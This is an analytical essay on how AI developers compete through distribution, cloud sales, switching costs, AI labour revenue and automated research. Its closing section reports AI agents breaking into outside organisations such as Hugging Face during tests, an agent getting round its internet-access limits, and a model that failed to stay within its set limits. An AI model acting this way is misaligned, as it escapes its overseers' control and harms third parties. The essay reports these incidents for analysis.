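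A rival can bid for a phone maker's business every year, but it has to outbid Google because the limits still allow payments. At $26 billion a year, Google's payments for search defaults come to about $6.5 billion a quarter, or nearly two-thirds of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Search advertising funds these payments, and a company whose assistant earns less from each user can't bid as much. A company can therefore use profits from an older product to gain users for a newer one, regardless of which company has the best model.

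European regulators have concentrated on data. The search data they require Google to share may improve the answers of rival AI services, but sharing it doesn't get those services installed on phones.

### Cloud companies that sell a competitor's model

Businesses often buy AI through the cloud company that runs their software, because the contract, security checks and billing are already in place. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude this way, and all three have competing AI products. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these companies could favour their own products in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity.

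The cloud companies have reasons not to disadvantage Claude. They keep part of what customers pay for it, rent Anthropic the chips it runs on and own shares in Anthropic. A customer who finds Claude slow or expensive on one cloud can buy it on another, and may move other business there as well.

That protection depends on the size of Claude's lead. If a cloud company's own model is clearly worse at programming, pushing it would annoy customers and bring in little revenue. If the two models are nearly equal, most customers won't object when the cloud company lists its own model first or discounts it, and the company keeps all the revenue instead of a part. A model maker that sells through competitors therefore gets the most help from them when its lead is large, which is when it needs that help least.

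### The company that owns the tool

People who write code with AI usually do so through a separate program, such as an editor, whose owner can decide which models it offers. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek worried that producers of leading models would extend their power into the products that businesses and consumers build on them. They urged regulators to watch for model makers combining with their suppliers or with the makers of applications.

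A dispute of this kind began in 2026, after SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, bought the code editor Cursor. In August OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed doing so on 12 November. Programmers who like both Cursor and OpenAI's models would then have to give up one of them. If many leave for a tool that still offers OpenAI's models, the model matters more to them than the tool. If they stay and pick another model, OpenAI loses customers and what it could have learned from their requests.

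Cursor can bargain with model suppliers because it has its own coding model, Composer. Perplexity also avoids depending on one supplier, by further training models from companies such as Meta and DeepSeek for its own service. DuckDuckGo, a small search company, lets people choose between ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's assistant in one chat window. Each of these companies can switch models more easily than a model maker can replace the users it would lose.

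### What it costs a customer to switch

Switching models can take programmers almost no effort. If their editor offers models from several developers, they pick another from a menu. A company that sends text to a model from its own software has to change a few lines of code, adjust its prompts for the new model and test the results.

Several things make it harder to switch AI providers. Chatbots store users' files and keep notes about their projects and preferences. Companies give an assistant access to email, databases and internal documents, and a new provider must pass the same security checks before it gets that access. Companies that run agents have often spent months writing instructions to suit one model's behavior, and those instructions may not work as well with another. Files are easy to copy, but permissions and tested instructions take longer to replace.

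Switching costs can keep a customer from moving to a cheaper model. Suppose two companies each spend $50,000 a month on a model, and a rival offers the same quality for 30% less, which would save each company $15,000 a month. The first company only sends text and gets text back. Adapting its software costs $15,000, which it recovers in a month, so it switches. The second runs agents that work with 40 internal systems, and rebuilding them would cost $300,000. It would need 20 months to recover that, and its current supplier could remove the reason to switch by matching the lower price in the meantime.

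The customers' behaviour so far fits both cases. Developers on Vercel seem to have moved their simpler work elsewhere but left the expensive work with Anthropic. Meta and Microsoft have steered their staff away from Claude, so large customers with their own models aren't easy to keep.

Frequent changes of leader make a company with high switching costs even less likely to move. If it needs 20 months to recover the cost of switching, it gains nothing by chasing a lead that typically lasts a few weeks, and will probably wait for its current supplier to catch up. High switching costs therefore protect the developer a company chose when it first built its agents, even if that developer later falls slightly behind.

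## Revenue from AI labour during a rapid takeoff

So far, AI developers have mostly sold software, as subscriptions for people who chat with a model and tokens for companies that build it into their own products. A company that uses an AI system to do a whole job can pay for it out of its wage bill, which is usually much bigger than its software budget. This difference matters most in a takeoff, when AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. If a takeoff lasts only months or a few years, a developer with a small lead might earn enormous sums before rivals respond. How much of that money it keeps depends on how many AI workers there are, who else sells them and who owns the chips they run on.

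### From subscriptions to wages

OpenAI once projected that ChatGPT would bring in $50 billion in 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* equates this to 210 million Plus subscriptions at about $240 a year each. The article also considers a scenario in which OpenAI's products make people who can work remotely 10% more productive. For someone who earns $80,000 a year, that would be worth about $8,000 a year, more than thirty times the price of the subscription. An AI system that did the whole job would be worth up to $80,000 a year.

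A developer's revenue from AI labour, meaning work that employers used to pay people to do, is roughly

revenue = chips serving customers × AI workers per chip × yearly earnings of each AI worker

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated how many AI workers OpenAI could run when GPT-5 was its main model. An AI worker means enough computing to match one person's daily work on tasks the model can do. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for serving customers, and Epoch AI estimated their output at around 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the output of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining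 the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million.

At the median, each chip ran about 15 AI workers. If each had earned $50,000 a year, OpenAI would have taken in $350 billion. Its annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was a little over $20 billion, or about $3,000 per AI worker. GPT-5 could do only parts of most jobs, and most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing.

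The supply of AI workers is growing faster than the supply of computing power. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that pace, agent capacity would grow about a hundredfold in three years. In October 2026 Epoch AI concluded that the current buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

### What a small quality edge is worth

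An example with invented numbers shows why the supply matters. Two developers each run 10 million AI workers for 2,000 hours a year, at a cost of $2 per worker-hour. The leader's workers get 10% more done in an hour, and employers can hire from either developer.

While AI workers are scarce, an employer who can't get one has to hire a person, so the price of an AI worker can rise to what a person would cost for the same output. Suppose that is $20 for an hour of the rival's work and $22 for an hour of the leader's, which produces 10% more. Once there are more AI workers than jobs for them, the rival will cut its price until it only just covers its costs.

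| | Rival's hourly price | Leader's hourly price | Rival's yearly profit before research | Leader's yearly profit before research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI workers scarce | $20 | $22 | $360 billion | $400 billion |
| AI workers plentiful | $2 | $2.20 | 0 | $4 billion |

In the scarce market, a 10% better worker brings in 10% more revenue, so r in the loop-gain formula is 1, half the value assumed in the earlier example. With the other values unchanged, loop gain is at most 0.9 (0.6 + 1 × 1 × 0.3), and the lead shrinks even if nobody else funds the rival. In the plentiful market, the leader makes all the profit, but that is $4 billion, less than half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

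When AI workers are scarce, having more chips also brings in more revenue than having slightly better workers. A rival with 20 million AI workers at $20 an hour would take in $800 billion, compared with $440 billion for the leader's 10 million.

The leader's edge is worth more on long jobs, because one mistake can spoil the whole job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and the leader's AI workers get each step right 99% of the time while the rival's get it right 98% of the time. The leader's workers finish 82% of jobs correctly and the rival's 67%. An employer who has to find and repair the failures might pay a good deal extra for the better worker. But if both cut their error rates tenfold, to reach 99.9% and 99.8%, they finish 98% and 96% of jobs correctly, and the cheaper one will often be good enough. A small edge therefore earns the most around the time AI first becomes reliable enough for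 a job.

### Falling prices and rising sales

Prices for AI work are already far below wages. Epoch AI estimates that a programming task that takes a person an hour and costs $50 to $100 cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. Customers kept most of that saving. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

Meanwhile, chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which names buying by OpenAI and Anthropic as the likeliest cause. The developers were getting much more work out of each chip, but competition forced them to pass much of the gain on to customers, and chip owners took some of the rest through higher rents.

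OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue still rose 4.6-fold during 2025. If prices for work of a given quality fell 13-fold that year, customers bought about 60 times as much of it.

But sales haven't closely followed general ability. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 as demand for coding and agents grew rapidly. During that time, OpenAI led Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the top score rose at about its usual pace. A developer's sales may jump when its models become good enough for one kind of work, even if they are only slightly ahead overall, or behind.

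AI companies still cannot capture most of the wage market. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a survey of 1,106 employed American adults in which one in five said AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. But in November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee.

Tamay Besiroglu helped to run Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that $500 billion of revenue at OpenAI would be a sign that AI was getting close to general automation. He said $100 billion would hardly change his view, because he expected it anyway. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $130 billion.

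### Growth that speeds up with size

Even a leader that sells AI labour at a good price pulls ahead only if it grows faster than its rivals. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) describes how a country could do this. Under ordinary growth, an economy's size doesn't affect its growth rate. If one country produces 60 units and another 40, and both grow 5% a year, the split stays 60 to 40.

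Davidson argues that this changes with AGI, by which he means AI and robots that can do both thinking and physical work. An economy could then spend its output on making more workers, who produce more output. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. If it did, and each economy's growth rate were proportional to its size, its output after t years would be

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

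where Y₀ is its output at the start and k measures how strongly size speeds up growth. With k = 0.001, the country that starts at 60 first grows at 6% a year and the one that starts at 40 at 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The follower grows faster every year but still ends up with a small share. The formula gives the leader infinite output before year 17, which no real economy could reach, but the leader's share passes 90% before that point.

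Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade freely grow together, as if they were one economy. Davidson therefore concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. He thinks a lead in AI could plausibly lift it above half, and points out that the US and its allies together already produce more than half.

For AI developers, the outcome depends on whether a bigger company gets a better return on each dollar it reinvests. If two developers each turn a dollar of profit into the same amount of extra capacity, they grow at the same rate and their shares don't change. Size could raise the return, because an improved model makes all of a developer's chips more productive. But developers that rent from the same cloud providers and buy from the same chip makers are trading partners in Davidson's sense, since one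 developer's orders help pay for the factories that will supply the others.

### One company against the rest of the world

In an appendix, Davidson calls it "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world, though he thinks it less likely than a country doing so. The company would first have to monopolise frontier AI, probably by automating AI research before anyone else. It could prolong that lead by buying most of the world's chips, since better demonstrations would attract investors and better methods would get more out of each chip. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals.

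The company would then control nearly all of the world's effective thinking but few of its factories and machines. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, so even spending $1 trillion a year would barely raise the company's share. To gain a large share, it would need robots and factories that build more robots and factories. If it began with $1 trillion of these and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have $1.7 trillion after nine months.

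He would bet against monthly doubling that early. He later added a note that he should have considered AI after a burst of automated research, which makes fast doubling more plausible. In a comment under the post, he described what might be the most plausible scenario, with a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and a doubling time that starts near a month and shortens. If the doubling time stayed at one month, $250 billion would become $16 trillion in six months. Reaching $400 trillion would take a doubling every 17 days on average, and he still expected the company to fall short.

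A six-month lead is also long by recent standards. The median lead on Epoch AI's index lasted about seven weeks. In that time, $1 trillion doubling monthly would reach only about $3 trillion. A few weeks' lead might cover far more technical progress during a takeoff, but the company would still have only those weeks to find sites, pour concrete and ship machines.

### How quickly rivals could copy

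Davidson thinks the best objection to his argument is that rivals can copy the leader. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart showing how the model's results improved with more computing per answer, and he thinks the chart alone made similar models much easier to build. Rivals can also train on the answers that the leader's models give, as they do now, and take apart any robot that reaches the market.

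Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, disagreed in the comments. He argued that people copy at human speed. If the leader's industry is advancing at 100 times the normal pace, a product will be long obsolete by the time engineers have spent months working out how it was made. Spying would also get harder, because hardly any people would know the secrets.

Davidson replied that followers would have AI as well, and he saw no reason why it should speed up invention more than copying, which starts with useful clues. Kokotajlo said that depended on how far behind the followers' AI was. In his group's scenario, AI that is six months behind does research roughly 100 times more slowly. Davidson conceded much of this. He said a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly, so copying could well be too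 slow.

Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what would happen next. Davidson expects software progress to stall, at which point followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If building the new physical economy then takes years, they have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the leader's factories to multiply so quickly that it already has more than half of the useful ones by then. He put the chance that superintelligent AI could go from better research to working nanobots within three months at between 5% and 50%. Nobody has evidence yet on how fast such factories could double.

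The commercial side of the argument is easier to judge from present behaviour. A company in Germany can hire an American developer's AI workers to help it copy another American company's product. A developer with no close rival could refuse such work. If several developers have similar models, one of them will probably accept it.

### The owners of chips and factories

An AI worker needs a chip and electricity, and for physical work it also needs machines. Davidson expects AI companies to supply the thinking while factories, materials and manual workers around the world supply the rest. If several developers offer similar AI workers, a German manufacturer can make them compete on price and keep most of the gain. A single developer can charge monopoly prices. A commenter doubted that several developers would compete so hard, because superintelligent systems could coordinate on prices.

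Some suppliers could bargain with a monopolist too. ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a leader might buy the company, win over its suppliers or bribe its staff. Davidson answered that much of ASML's knowledge is in its engineers' heads or on offline computers, and that working around it would take the leader many months.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive growth but not a separate AI economy that leaves everyone else behind. They told Patel that AI can work much more efficiently within existing markets and supply chains than on its own. Every input has to grow together. By Erdil's rough figures, a 1% increase in labour raises output by 0.6%, and a 1% increase in capital raises it by 0.3%. Doubling the number of workers without adding capital would therefore raise output by about half, so a developer with an endless supply of AI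 workers would still depend on other people's capital.

They also don't expect research to be automated long before other work. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI that could do a researcher's entire job could also do most other jobs, so most of its value would come from wide use across the economy. On that view, AI labour would earn a lot, but the leader would get little head start. Their timescale is also much longer than Kokotajlo's. Erdil guessed that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does around 2045.

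Chips now limit the supply of AI labour, and no developer has close to half of them. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and xAI together had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The world had 12–16 million in operation, depending on how long new chips take to install. That gives the five developers 38–51% of the total, and OpenAI, the largest, 11–15%. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image generators and the systems that choose what people see on social networks.

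The leading developers' share of AI compute can still grow quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world total and quadruple their compute each year, while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production. For it to keep quadrupling, the world's spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from roughly $1 trillion in 2027. Five doublings would bring spending to $32 trillion, about a quarter of today's world output, so Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

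Developers would then bid against each other for a supply of chips that none of them could expand quickly. As in Brett Winton's argument about SpaceX, the chips' owners would collect part of what the AI workers earned, even if one developer gained on another.

### What governments might do

A company on course to outproduce the world would worry its own government, because industrial strength can be turned into weapons. Davidson expects such a company to fight antitrust cases, lobby hard and try to make the government dependent on its services. Kokotajlo suggested that it might instead persuade the government to merge the country's AI compute into one project to stay ahead of China. The company's models would then run on most of the chips, and the government would have removed the company's rivals.

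Other governments have some leverage as well. If AI workers run a factory in Germany, Germany can tax what the factory produces, whoever owns the AI.

To protect its national lead, the US could stop its developers from selling AI labour abroad, which would slow copying. But Davidson thinks a ban would also cost the developers a huge amount of income and could drive their customers to Chinese competitors. A developer might also limit its own sales to slow copying. Kokotajlo expects a leader that is far enough ahead to keep its best systems to itself and sell only the second best.

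## Automated AI research and a leader that needs customers less

A developer that doesn't sell its best systems needs another way to benefit from being ahead. Automated AI research could provide one, because the developer's best model would help build the next without having to be sold. The better this works, the less a leader depends on customers, their data and newly hired researchers, though someone still has to pay for the chips.

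### What becomes of each loop

User data would lose the most importance if AI research were automated. The developer's own engineers would use the AI researcher, and a computer could check much of its work. If the model rewrites a program to make training faster, for example, a test run shows whether it succeeded. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the abilities that help to improve AI from the broader ones that customers pay for. Only the first kind has to improve for research to speed itself up. A developer could therefore pull far ahead in research while its products improved slowly, perhaps because the broader abilities need data it doesn't have. It would still want customers' data when it started selling AI labour.

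The talent loop would shrink but not disappear. AI systems could take over much of the programming and routine testing, so a developer would need fewer new researchers. But if they remain poor at judging which ideas are worth trying, the supply of people with good judgement would limit progress, and adding more AI researchers would help less and less. The developer would then depend on a small group, and would lose more than it does now if one of them left for a rival.

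Revenue would still matter because it pays for chips, which AI systems doing research need both to run and to test ideas. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents inside the company had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Once AI systems do the research, customers' use would start to slow the leader's progress instead of speeding it up. Serving customers already takes chips from research during a shortage, and using those chips for customers would mean giving up more research as the AI systems improve. Selling the best model also lets rivals train on its answers.

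The loop-gain formula needs one more term to cover this. If *a* is the part of the next lead that comes from using the present lead in research, then

next lead = (p + a + r × s × c) × present lead

In the earlier example, p was 0.6 and the revenue term was 0.3 when the rival's investors made up half the revenue difference. The leader's lead then grows if a is more than 0.1. A developer with no revenue advantage needs a to be more than 0.4, or more than 0.2 if it raises p to 0.8 by keeping its models secret. In this example, secrecy adds 0.2, which replaces part of the 0.3 from revenue.

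### Moving a fifth of the chips to research

This example uses invented numbers to show what a developer gives up by moving chips from customers to research. The developer has a million chips. Half serve customers, who pay $40 billion a year, and half do research. A normal year of research improves its models enough to add $20 billion to yearly revenue. The developer moves 200,000 chips from customers to research for one year, then moves them back.

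The leader loses 40% of its revenue for that year, or $16 billion, and has 40% more chips for research. How much faster the research goes depends on what was holding it back. If the extra chips mostly run experiments that are less and less useful, research might go 10% faster. If AI researchers turn chips into progress at a constant rate, it goes 40% faster.

| | Research goes 10% faster | Research goes 40% faster |
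|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost during the year | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Extra progress by the end of the year | 1.2 months | 4.8 months |
| Extra yearly revenue afterwards | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Time to recover the loss | 8 years | 2 years |

Both payback times assume that the advantage lasts. If imitation by rivals halves the extra revenue each year, the developer in the better case collects $8 billion, then $4 billion, then $2 billion, and the total approaches but never reaches $16 billion. In the worse case it recovers about $4 billion.

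Anthropic's actual figures make the trade look even worse. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on compute for paying customers brought in about $6.80, of which about $5.50 was left after partners' fees and marketing. Even if short-term compute cost three times the normal price, that $5.50 would buy nearly twice as much compute as the company would free by turning the customers away. As long as it can buy chips, a developer with margins like these gets more research compute by serving customers.

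The trade makes sense when a developer can't get more chips at a reasonable price, or can't get them soon enough. Developers order most of their capacity more than a year ahead, and one that expects a takeoff within that year may care more about saving months than about money. Its shareholders might disagree. But Anthropic's co-founders hold a slight majority of votes on most matters, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns investors that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must weigh their financial interests against its stated public purpose. Anthropic could therefore turn paying customers away for a year more easily than most companies.

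### How much of the research AI does now

Almost everything known about automated AI research comes from the developers. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" less than 1% of its AI research and engineering in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures Claude's share of the work, so it can rise without research going any faster, for instance if Claude leads the easier projects or ones that nobody would otherwise have done.

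In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

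Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted, and that the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In its August risk report, however, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

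Both figures can be right. Suppose writing code used to take half of a researcher's time and now takes an eighth as long. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5 / 8 = 0.56 of the time it used to, which makes the researcher about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the researcher would only be twice as fast. Much of the extra code may also be of little use.

The strongest claim is in Anthropic's share prospectus. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the amended version of 2 November, in which the company states that, based on internal estimates for future models, it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous abilities. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement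 threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports the same passage and adds that Anthropic had not found any current model to be past the threshold and was still evaluating data. The company also admitted that it hadn't always noticed accelerations promptly and might miss one again.

A risk warning in a prospectus protects a company from lawsuits, so lawyers have reason to include anything that might happen. The warning also signals to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. thezvi reads the original filing as making self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan, with the company claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve self-improvement. Some outside researchers are unimpressed, including Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who is quoted in Scientific American as saying the big AI companies are all joining a "hype train".

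Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says, "We are not there yet". According to UA.News, the company doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. A leader that kept such oversight would still depend somewhat on human researchers, even if its models could do the research without them.

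### Whether the research loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would speed up if a developer got no more people or chips. Each gain makes the AI systems doing the research better but also uses up some of the easier ideas. Progress accelerates only if the first effect is larger than the second.

They measure ability on Epoch AI's index, and their rough calculation has three parts.

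- One more point on the index requires training methods that are about 15% more efficient, meaning that they reach a given level with that much less compute.
- Efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. If that relationship holds, research effort has to rise about 15% for each point gained, or progress slows down.
- Reports from engineers about how much AI helps them suggest that each point has actually raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

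The research loop therefore supplies about 60% of what it would need to sustain an acceleration by itself. Cunningham and colleagues add that the 9% has been rising and that self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future.

The same threshold determines whether a lead grows. Suppose two developers have the same people and chips, and neither copies the other. Below the threshold, each developer's progress slows as it advances, so the follower, being at an earlier stage, moves faster than the leader and the gap in points shrinks. Above it, the gap widens, as in the earlier example of two developers six months apart.

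The 15% threshold is far from certain. It uses an estimate that training methods improve threefold a year, which covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year for all the methods that go into a model. Using that estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. But research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold a year lately, given how many chips OpenAI's coding agents now use, and that raises the threshold. The calculation therefore can't show whether the developers have passed it.

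Customers matter again when the model includes money. If better models bring in more revenue, and revenue buys chips for training and experiments, the strength of those loops adds to the strength of the research loop. With the research loop at 0.6, the loops through money would have to add at least 0.4, bringing the total to 1, for progress to accelerate. On these estimates, a developer that gave up its customers would also give up its best chance of an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loops through the economy to be slower, though, because turning output into chips takes time. If the research loop passes 1 on its own, a leader could pull ahead before its rivals benefited from their revenue.

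*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a measure like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of new cases each case causes. If an improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than its own size, gains compound from one generation of models to the next. Compounding can begin before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be fast without it. This makes it hard to tell from the top of a leaderboard whether a developer has stopped needing its customers.

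### Too few chips to test the ideas

The main argument against a runaway research loop is that AI research consists largely of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Automated researchers may think of ideas faster, but that doesn't add chips to test them on.

Suppose a developer has enough chips to test 100 ideas a month, and 5 of them work. AI researchers then start proposing 1,000 ideas a month, but the developer can still test only 100. If the AI researchers choose which ideas to test no better than people do, 5 will still work. If they choose twice as well, 10 will work, so a tenfold increase in ideas doubles the rate of discovery. To do better, they would have to find ways to test ideas with fewer chips, which much ordinary research already aims to do.

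The key question is how far clever researchers can make up for missing chips, and nobody has measured this well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate it in 2025 from how developers responded to changes in the relative cost of people and compute, but their results were inconclusive. A developer could find out by randomly giving some teams more chips and others more researchers, but the experiment would be expensive, and the developer might not publish the results.

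If chips are the limit, a leader needs its customers almost as much as before, unless it has another business to pay for the chips. Google, which has the most AI compute, would then gain the most from automated research.

### Models that developers held back in 2026

Several developers kept strong models from most customers during 2026, usually for safety reasons. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Restricting Mythos cost Anthropic little because the two are variants of the same underlying model, and Fable could earn back most of what that model had cost to develop.

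OpenAI gave up more. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had started releasing only that month, and by November Epoch AI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September with restricted access, and a month later thezvi described it as still in its evaluation period. Google could wait because its advertising revenue covers its costs.

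These cases show that a developer can go without sales of its best model for a few months. All three still had other sales, though, and a longer delay would cost much more. Anthropic's income comes mostly from its newest models, so a company that stopped releasing new ones would soon be relying on old products to compete for customers.

In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by the model behind its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but it still had not released the model. Outsiders can't tell from public releases how much such models help with AI research, so a leader's real advantage may be larger than its position on the index suggests.

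### Paying for a lab that sells little

A developer without customers could still get money from investors who believe in its models. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors expecting future profit already finance most AI developers' budgets, and suggest including a better model's effect on fundraising, as well as on sales, in the money loop. Better models would then bring in more capital, which would buy more chips, even without customers.

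A rival with no customers would have difficulty raising enough money to keep up. Observer reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, nearly all for compute. If about two-thirds of that still goes to research, the rival would have to raise about $47 billion in a year to match Anthropic's research spending. The $1.1 billion that David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised would have paid for about five weeks of Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026.

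Anthropic raised more than $47 billion in November, but it already had rapidly growing revenue from customers. Its quarterly revenue had risen about twelvefold in a year, going by the figures in tv3.lt's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*, and investors still worried about an AI bubble. Lenders would be harder to persuade than shareholders to fund a leader with fewer customers, since they don't share in the profits if the company succeeds and want to see the income that will repay them.

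Secrecy makes this harder, because investors can't try a model that the developer won't release, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate the model's abilities. Published discoveries like OpenAI's manuscripts help, and reports from independent evaluators working inside the company would too, but a developer that wanted to hide how far ahead it was could use neither. The lab most likely to manage without selling AI is therefore one that belongs to a rich company, or one that has built up a reserve from earlier sales and share issues, as Anthropic has.

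### When a safety incident stops the researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after finding that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would stop other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had better safeguards.

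The halt on tool use matters most for automated research. Human researchers can keep reading, planning and working with older models while a new model is under suspicion. But if the new model does the research, the work stops unless the developer falls back on its previous model, losing whatever advantage the new one gave it.

Customers also provide income during a research pause. OpenAI continued to sell its released models in August and September while part of its research was paused. A lab without customers would keep paying for its chips with no revenue.

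So far the pauses have been too short to visibly change the order of the leading developers. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a developer that makes no progress for two weeks misses about half a point of improvement. If automated research made progress four times as fast, a four-week pause would mean missing more than four points, which is larger than the gap at eight of the nine changes of leading company between 2024 and June 2026. That would make a leader less willing to pause alone, and Anthropic already isn't willing to slow down by itself. According to thezvi, Anthropic commits in its prospectus to accepting embedded outside evaluators, but makes the rest of its proposal to slow AI development conditional on the whole industry joining in.
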